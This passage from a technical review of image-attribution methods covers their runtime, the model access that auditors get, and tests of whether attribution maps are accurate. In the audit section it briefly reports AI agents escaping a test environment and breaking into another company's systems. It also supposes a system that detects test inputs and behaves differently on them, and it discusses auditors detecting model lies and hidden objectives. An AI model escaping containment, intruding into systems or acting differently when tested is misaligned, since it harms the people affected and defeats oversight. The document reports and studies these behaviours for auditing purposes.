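Batching probably explains much of the difference between the two runtimes for gradient times input. The faster runtime comes from processing 128 images together in 0.067 seconds. A graphics card that processes one image at a time leaves much of its capacity unused and repeats the fixed delay of starting each operation for every image.

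Batching may also explain why occlusion took 16 times as long as RISE in the eight-network benchmark. With 625 positions for occlusion and 4,000 masks for RISE, occlusion should be about six times faster. The order could reverse if occlusion ran its covered images one at a time while RISE processed many masks together. A smaller occlusion step or fewer RISE masks would have the same effect, so the 11 seconds can't be taken as occlusion's normal run time.

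The number of passes predicts running time better within one controlled set-up. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* also timed its own method, which runs 500 optimisation steps, or about 1,000 passes, in 1.58 seconds, or about 1.6 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, the 6.34 seconds for RISE correspond to about 4,000 passes, the number of masks that Petsiuk and colleagues used for VGG-16.

Integrated gradients needs the gradient at many points on a path from a blank image to the photograph. Because the basic version fixes these points in advance, the network can process them together. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.6 milliseconds per step for a ResNet-101 on an A100 GPU with a batch size of 64. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports about 1.2 seconds per image with a batch size of one, or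 6 milliseconds per step if it used the 200 steps it gives as a typical budget. A rival method that averaged 2,040 steps took about 12 seconds, also 6 milliseconds per step.

Learned masks take a long time to compute, probably in part because an optimiser's steps must run one after another. A user can optimise masks for several images in parallel, which reduces the average time per image but doesn't produce any one mask sooner.

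Memory limits how many images fit in a batch. For one image, the convolutional layers of VGG-16 produce about 13.5 million activations, which take up 54 megabytes at four bytes each. A backward pass needs most of these activations, but a forward pass needs only one layer's input and output at a time, which take up at most about 26 megabytes. The difference is larger in networks with many layers of similar size.

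Some backward methods need far more memory than this. In the ResNet-50 comparison, gradient times input used 12 gigabytes for 128 images. Full-Grad, which also collects gradients from inside the network, used 51 gigabytes for 32 images, about 17 times as much per image.

Fixed delays and software can affect running time more than small differences in computation do. Grad-CAM was the fastest method in a face-recognition test, a result that *FAME* (2026) attributes to its shorter backward pass. But in the ResNet-50 comparison, Grad-CAM took 30% longer than gradient times input. SmoothGrad, which averages several gradient maps, took 21 milliseconds in the eight-network benchmark, while a single gradient map took 32 milliseconds. The amount of computation can't explain this order. The single map's time may include start-up work, which *Beyond Output Faithfulness* excluded by running one image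 before measuring.

A pass also takes longer in a larger model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesises pictures for features inside an image-generating diffusion model. It uses 100 steps, fewer than any of the classifier searches described earlier, but each picture still takes about a minute on an A100. The method must first record how strongly the features respond across a dataset, which takes even more computation and several graphics cards.

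### What each level of access allows

Explanation researchers often call RISE and occlusion black-box methods, although both use the class probability. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as submitting inputs and analysing outputs, and classify access to sampling probabilities, embeddings and internal activations as grey-box. A service can therefore offer black-box access in their sense without returning the class probabilities that occlusion normally uses.

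What a user can do with a hosted model depends on what the service returns:

- If it returns only text or a label, the user can record where the answer changes as the square moves. Estimating probabilities from 20 repetitions, as with text, would take 12,500 replies for 625 positions.
- If it returns probabilities, 625 requests are enough for the same map. If the service reports only the few most likely answers, the map has a gap wherever the answer of interest drops off the list.
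- If it returns embeddings of images, the user can train an inverter. With as many photographs as Allakhverdov and colleagues used, this would take 115,000 requests.

Downloading a model's weights gives white-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as models whose developers have released at least some details. It also describes companies as increasingly restrictive about their data and architectures, so external researchers often rely on black-box interaction, while internal teams may have full access.

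Outside evaluators with a formal role don't necessarily get much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access depends on the developer's discretion and often consists of black-box queries, while access to internals remains highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that some evaluators see the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It suggests that the highest level might suit models whose capabilities have suddenly increased, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

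A serious incident doesn't guarantee access either. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An investigator who can't run the model can't apply any of the three families directly and has to rely on logs and other records.

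### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that audits need white-box access and documents such as training details and internal test results. Queries can show that a model fails on some inputs, but no finite number can rule out failures on the rest. Black-box access also hides the system's parts. If a filter blocks a harmful request, for example, the auditor can't tell how the model behind it would have answered.

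They also object that black-box explanation, which changes the input and watches the output, can give misleading results and that a developer can exploit the method. A system could, for instance, detect that half-covered pictures are tests and apply a different rule to them. White-box access would also let the auditor use gradient-based methods and examine the computation directly.

One example is a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this behaviour than any number of acceptable answers, though how strong would depend on the quality of the classifiers.

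In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should be guaranteed at least black-box access, because its results come from the system itself and the same test still works after the developer changes the model. It also protects trade secrets and takes fewer resources. They agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and suggest adding, for example, log-probabilities. The two papers differ mainly on how often an auditor needs access to the whole system.

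Goyal and colleagues tested how much extra access helps in three kinds of audit. They trained small networks as auditors, varying their size and the queries and internal layers available to them. The auditors had to measure how differently a classifier treats two groups, detect when a developer reports the response to a different input, and detect lies by language models.

When the auditing network was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error for the difference between groups by 0.04 to 0.10, while more internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is as expected, because the difference is a property of the outputs. Detecting false reports was impossible from the classifier's yes-or-no predictions alone, but seeing the raw score helped, as did seeing the last and first hidden layers.

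For lies, the table gives the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts, but each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't been trained on. For one kind, the auditor did worse with hidden layers than with only log-probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor learned details specific to its training examples.

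These results support asking what an audit is for before deciding how much access it needs. They only partly answer Casper and colleagues, because the simulated auditors saw activations but didn't use gradients or retrain the models, and two of the three tasks used small classifiers with five inputs. Goyal and colleagues themselves cite a test in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

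For explanations of images, the case for white-box access is strongest when the question is about a hidden unit or layer. An auditor can test whether covering a dog's face lowers the score for "dog" by looking only at the outputs. The main difficulty in that test is choosing what to fill the covered area with, and gradients don't solve it. White-box access also makes it possible to produce misleading pictures, such as those from guided backpropagation, but an auditor needs the same access to run the weight-randomisation test that shows they are misleading.

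Companies could provide more access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that run the auditor's analysis on the company's own servers, secure rooms at the company's offices, and legal duties like those of financial auditors. Such an interface could return a gradient map for a submitted photograph. The company would have to limit what it returned, because some internal quantities reveal the weights, as the gradient of a linear classifier does.

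### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the question as well as the access:

| Question | Score access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Which region supports this label? | Occlusion, or random masks if the evidence may occur twice | Grad-CAM, checked with occlusion |
| Why this class rather than another? | Occlusion, recording the difference between the two scores | Grad-CAM for that difference, checked with occlusion |
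| How would small changes to the pixels affect the score? | Impractical for a full image | Gradient |
| What does this unit respond to in general? | For a class score, photographs that score highly | Photographs that excite the unit, with synthesised images |
| What does this layer retain of the image? | Not possible | Search or trained inverter |

A user who can read only one layer's activations can still train a network to reconstruct inputs from them, find the photographs that most strongly activate a unit in that layer, or measure how the unit's activation changes when they cover parts of a photograph.

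A user with white-box access and many images can run Grad-CAM, which is fast, on all of them and then occlusion, a more direct test, on the most puzzling ones. For 10,000 photographs, Grad-CAM takes at most 20,000 passes, and adding occlusion for the 100 most puzzling brings the total to about 82,500. Running occlusion on all 10,000 would take 6.25 million passes.

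## Tests of whether the explanations are accurate

A sharp attribution map can be wrong about the network, as guided backpropagation showed. A map that cuts out an object perfectly can also explain very little. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. The middle bar and the missing strokes on the left distinguish it from an 8 or a 9. A map that marks the whole digit doesn't show this, and a good map may have to mark an empty area.

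Many tests alter the image where the map has its highest values and measure how the network responds, because comparing the map with boxes that people draw around objects doesn't reliably test its accuracy. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, an accurate map marks the road, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that the comparison would count this as an error.

### Pixel flipping

Samek and colleagues divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the regions by their values in the map. They replaced the regions with random pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the class score after each replacement. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. The result is the average fall in the score:

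AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ]

where xₖ is the image after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and L is 100. They then average this over all images. If the score starts at 10 and two replacements lower it to 6 and then 5, the result is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. Replacing the same two regions in the opposite order might give scores of 9 and 5, for a result of only 2. A higher value therefore means a better ranking. Samek and colleagues repeated the process with ten sets of random pixels, so testing one map took about 1,000 passes.

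Samek and colleagues compared three backward methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. Relevance propagation did best on all three, followed by the deconvnet and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. The network used for SUN397 was trained on MIT Places, and they suggest that its gradients are less reliable on images unlike its training data.

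Samek and colleagues, most of whom had also invented relevance propagation, point out that their test doesn't depend on that method's conservation rule. The comparison is less fair to the gradient. Their gradient maps ignore signs, so a region can rank highly because changing it would raise the score. A gradient also describes the effect of small changes, while the test replaces whole regions. They themselves write that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem.

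### Deletion and insertion scores

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* describes deletion and insertion curves as the standard benchmarks for attribution maps. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats both curves as variations of pixel flipping with the same flaws.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the two scores, use a different fill for each. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, but insert them into a blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier can label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. Blur would work badly for deletion, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. If both tests used the same fill, they would be closely related, because inserting the most important pixels gives the same image as deleting all the others (*Evaluating Feature Attribution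 Methods in the Image Domain*, 2022).

Both scores favour methods that work by deletion. RISE averages class probabilities over partly blackened photographs, and the deletion test measures the class probability as pixels turn black. RISE maps are therefore computed from thousands of trials of the operation used in the test, whereas a gradient map is a prediction of its effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a method that sets features to zero should in theory be the upper bound when the test measures changes in probability.

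This advantage doesn't guarantee a win. The sliding square also works by deletion, but it did worse than Grad-CAM in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison.

Changing a map's smoothness or resolution can also improve one score while worsening the other. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a finished map improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that a finer grid improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but lowered insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. Blurring adds no information about the network, so some of RISE's lead on insertion may come from the smoothness of its maps.

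### Retraining after removal

A photograph with most of its pixels covered is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score may fall regardless of which pixels are covered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, but the original network had not learned to classify images like these.

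Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the map ranks the pixels well, accuracy should fall sharply when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels. In that test, a good map should preserve accuracy.

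| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy with top 90% removed | Accuracy with only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |

SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image. VarGrad did about as well in the removal test, with 10.4%. Removing pixels according to the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than removing them at random.

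The reverse test gives almost the opposite ranking. Guided backpropagation did best, and SmoothGrad-Squared did no better than chance. Hooker and colleagues consider this test easier and less able to distinguish between the methods. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to treat the removal test as a general measure of accuracy. Outlines may be enough to recognise many objects. If so, keeping only the pixels in a map of outlines would preserve the class well, but removing them would leave plenty of other evidence for it.

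Negative values explain part of the poor results. The ranking puts them last, so the test leaves pixels with strongly negative values in the image. Squaring the values before ranking improved guided backpropagation's result by about 8 points. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) shows how the remaining pixels can reveal the class. If stripes are evidence for "tiger" and against "tabby", the test removes stripes from photographs of tigers and leaves them in photographs of tabbies, so the new network can learn that stripes mean "tabby".

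*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole from which the new network can recognise the bird. A variant called ROAD hides the outline by filling the hole with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed maps, but smoothing those maps removed the difference.

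A more basic objection is that ROAR tests the data more than the original network. Suppose the original network recognises cars only by the left wheel. A map that marks just that wheel is correct, but a new network trained on images without that wheel can learn to use the right one, so accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also argue that removing different fractions of the pixels can reveal redundancy.

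This is a reasonable defence of good results, apart from the bias towards blur, but a bad result doesn't show that a map misrepresents the original network.

### Images with known answers

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid training a new network for every map by generating the images themselves. They created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They can remove a wing and render the bird again without leaving a hole. They also removed random bird parts in half of the training images, so incomplete birds were not new to the network.

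One test removes parts of each test image, one at a time, and records how much the class score falls. It then ranks the parts by this fall and by their total value in the attribution map, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings. The correctness score is ½ + ρ/2, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0.5 means they are uncorrelated.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
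|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | – | – | 0.74 |

Neither input modification nor the backward methods scored highest on every network. RISE scored highest on the transformer, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and integrated gradients on ResNet-50, where even the best score corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing maps tend to highlight the important areas but don't reliably show their relative importance.

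Another of their tests checks whether the map moves to the correct parts of the input when the user selects a different class. Guessing would score 0.5. Integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the three networks. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG-16 but only 0.48 on the transformer.

The "known answer" in the correctness test comes from removing one part at a time. It therefore measures the same thing as occlusion, with cleaner images, and has the same problem with redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they calculate their estimate as if the network processed each part separately.

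*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies a similar single-deletion test to ImageNet models and ranks 23 methods. It reports that integrated gradients can beat both class activation methods and input modification, and that the signs of the values matter more than researchers had assumed. ROAR's results suggested the opposite on both points. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the image, while a single-deletion test measures whether a region raised or lowered this network's score. The single-deletion test is closer to the purpose of a post-hoc explanation.

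*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tests maps on images of circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so a map that marks them is wrong. In a real photograph of a bird, the network might use the background, so marking it wouldn't necessarily be an error. Many of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse maps. The test still doesn't fully determine the correct map, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

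Other recent benchmarks combine several metrics. Nishankar and colleagues use five, covering faithfulness, localisation, robustness and complexity. Adding metrics helps only if each can detect a bad map. For example, in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which tests classifiers of satellite and aerial images, a random map scored better than every explanation method on one metric for two of the three datasets.

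*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking RISE maps of tissue images against other occlusion methods and gradient methods, and testing them with deletion and insertion or with ROAR. It also recommends comparing the maps with regions marked by experts. This comparison can show whether a network uses medically sensible evidence, but a mismatch could come from an error in either the network or the map.

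### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution values can't show how a network's output changes near a given input, however precisely they are computed. For example, they can't show whether increasing a feature would raise the score.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single features, the value it assigns to each feature depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

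The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Two models with one feature each, f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5), show how the proof works when the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.

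| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution of x | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 for both models, yet increasing x raises f and lowers g. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a similar pair exists for any two behaviours the user wants to distinguish. If a rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to recognise one behaviour with probability 0.8, its guarantee for the other can be no better than 0.2, and random guessing can match both guarantees.

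This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that Shapley values fail on a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests were demanding because they concerned the effect of changing a single pixel, so they are weaker evidence about whether a map can find an important region.

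The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, LIME, occlusion or RISE, because their values don't have to add up in this way. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods work for linear models. For larger changes, the user can query the network directly. Suppose its output can't change faster than L times the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, the probability of detecting it is at least

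1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries raise that chance to 92%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries when ten features can change together.

Scoring features in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed.

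### When methods answer different questions

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Let the output be f(x, y) = max(x, y), with x = y = 1, and let 0 stand for a missing input. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both x and y a value of 0.

The gradient isn't defined at this tie, because increasing either input raises the output but decreasing either one alone changes nothing. Software still returns a value, which depends on how it calculates the maximum. If it sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, then y + ReLU(x − y) gives all the credit to y, and x + ReLU(y − x) gives it all to x. Some software splits the credit equally.

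| Method | x | y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | How much does the output fall without this input? |
| Gradient, one input credited | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | How would a small change affect the output? |
| Gradient, tie shared | ½ | ½ | How would a small change affect the output? |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | What is this input's average contribution over all orders? |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | What is the average output when this input is present? |

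The disagreement remains when x and y are only nearly equal. If x is 1.01 and y is 1, the gradient is (1, 0), but removing x lowers the output by only 0.01. Both results are correct, because a small increase in x raises the output by the same amount, and y can almost fully replace x if x is missing.

In the tied case, the deletion test can't distinguish between the maps. The output stays at 1 when only one input is removed and falls to 0 when both are, so every deletion order gets the same score. Under a test that removes one input at a time, (0, 0) would be the correct map. That result is right if the user wants to know whether hiding one wheel of a car would change the network's output, but misleading if they want to know whether the network uses wheels at all. The user therefore has to decide which question they want answered before choosing a test.

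These tests don't apply directly to synthesised or reconstructed images, because those images don't rank the parts of an existing photograph. The closest equivalents are the experiments described earlier, in which people predicted a unit's response to new photographs, or researchers recoloured an apple and inverted the new code.
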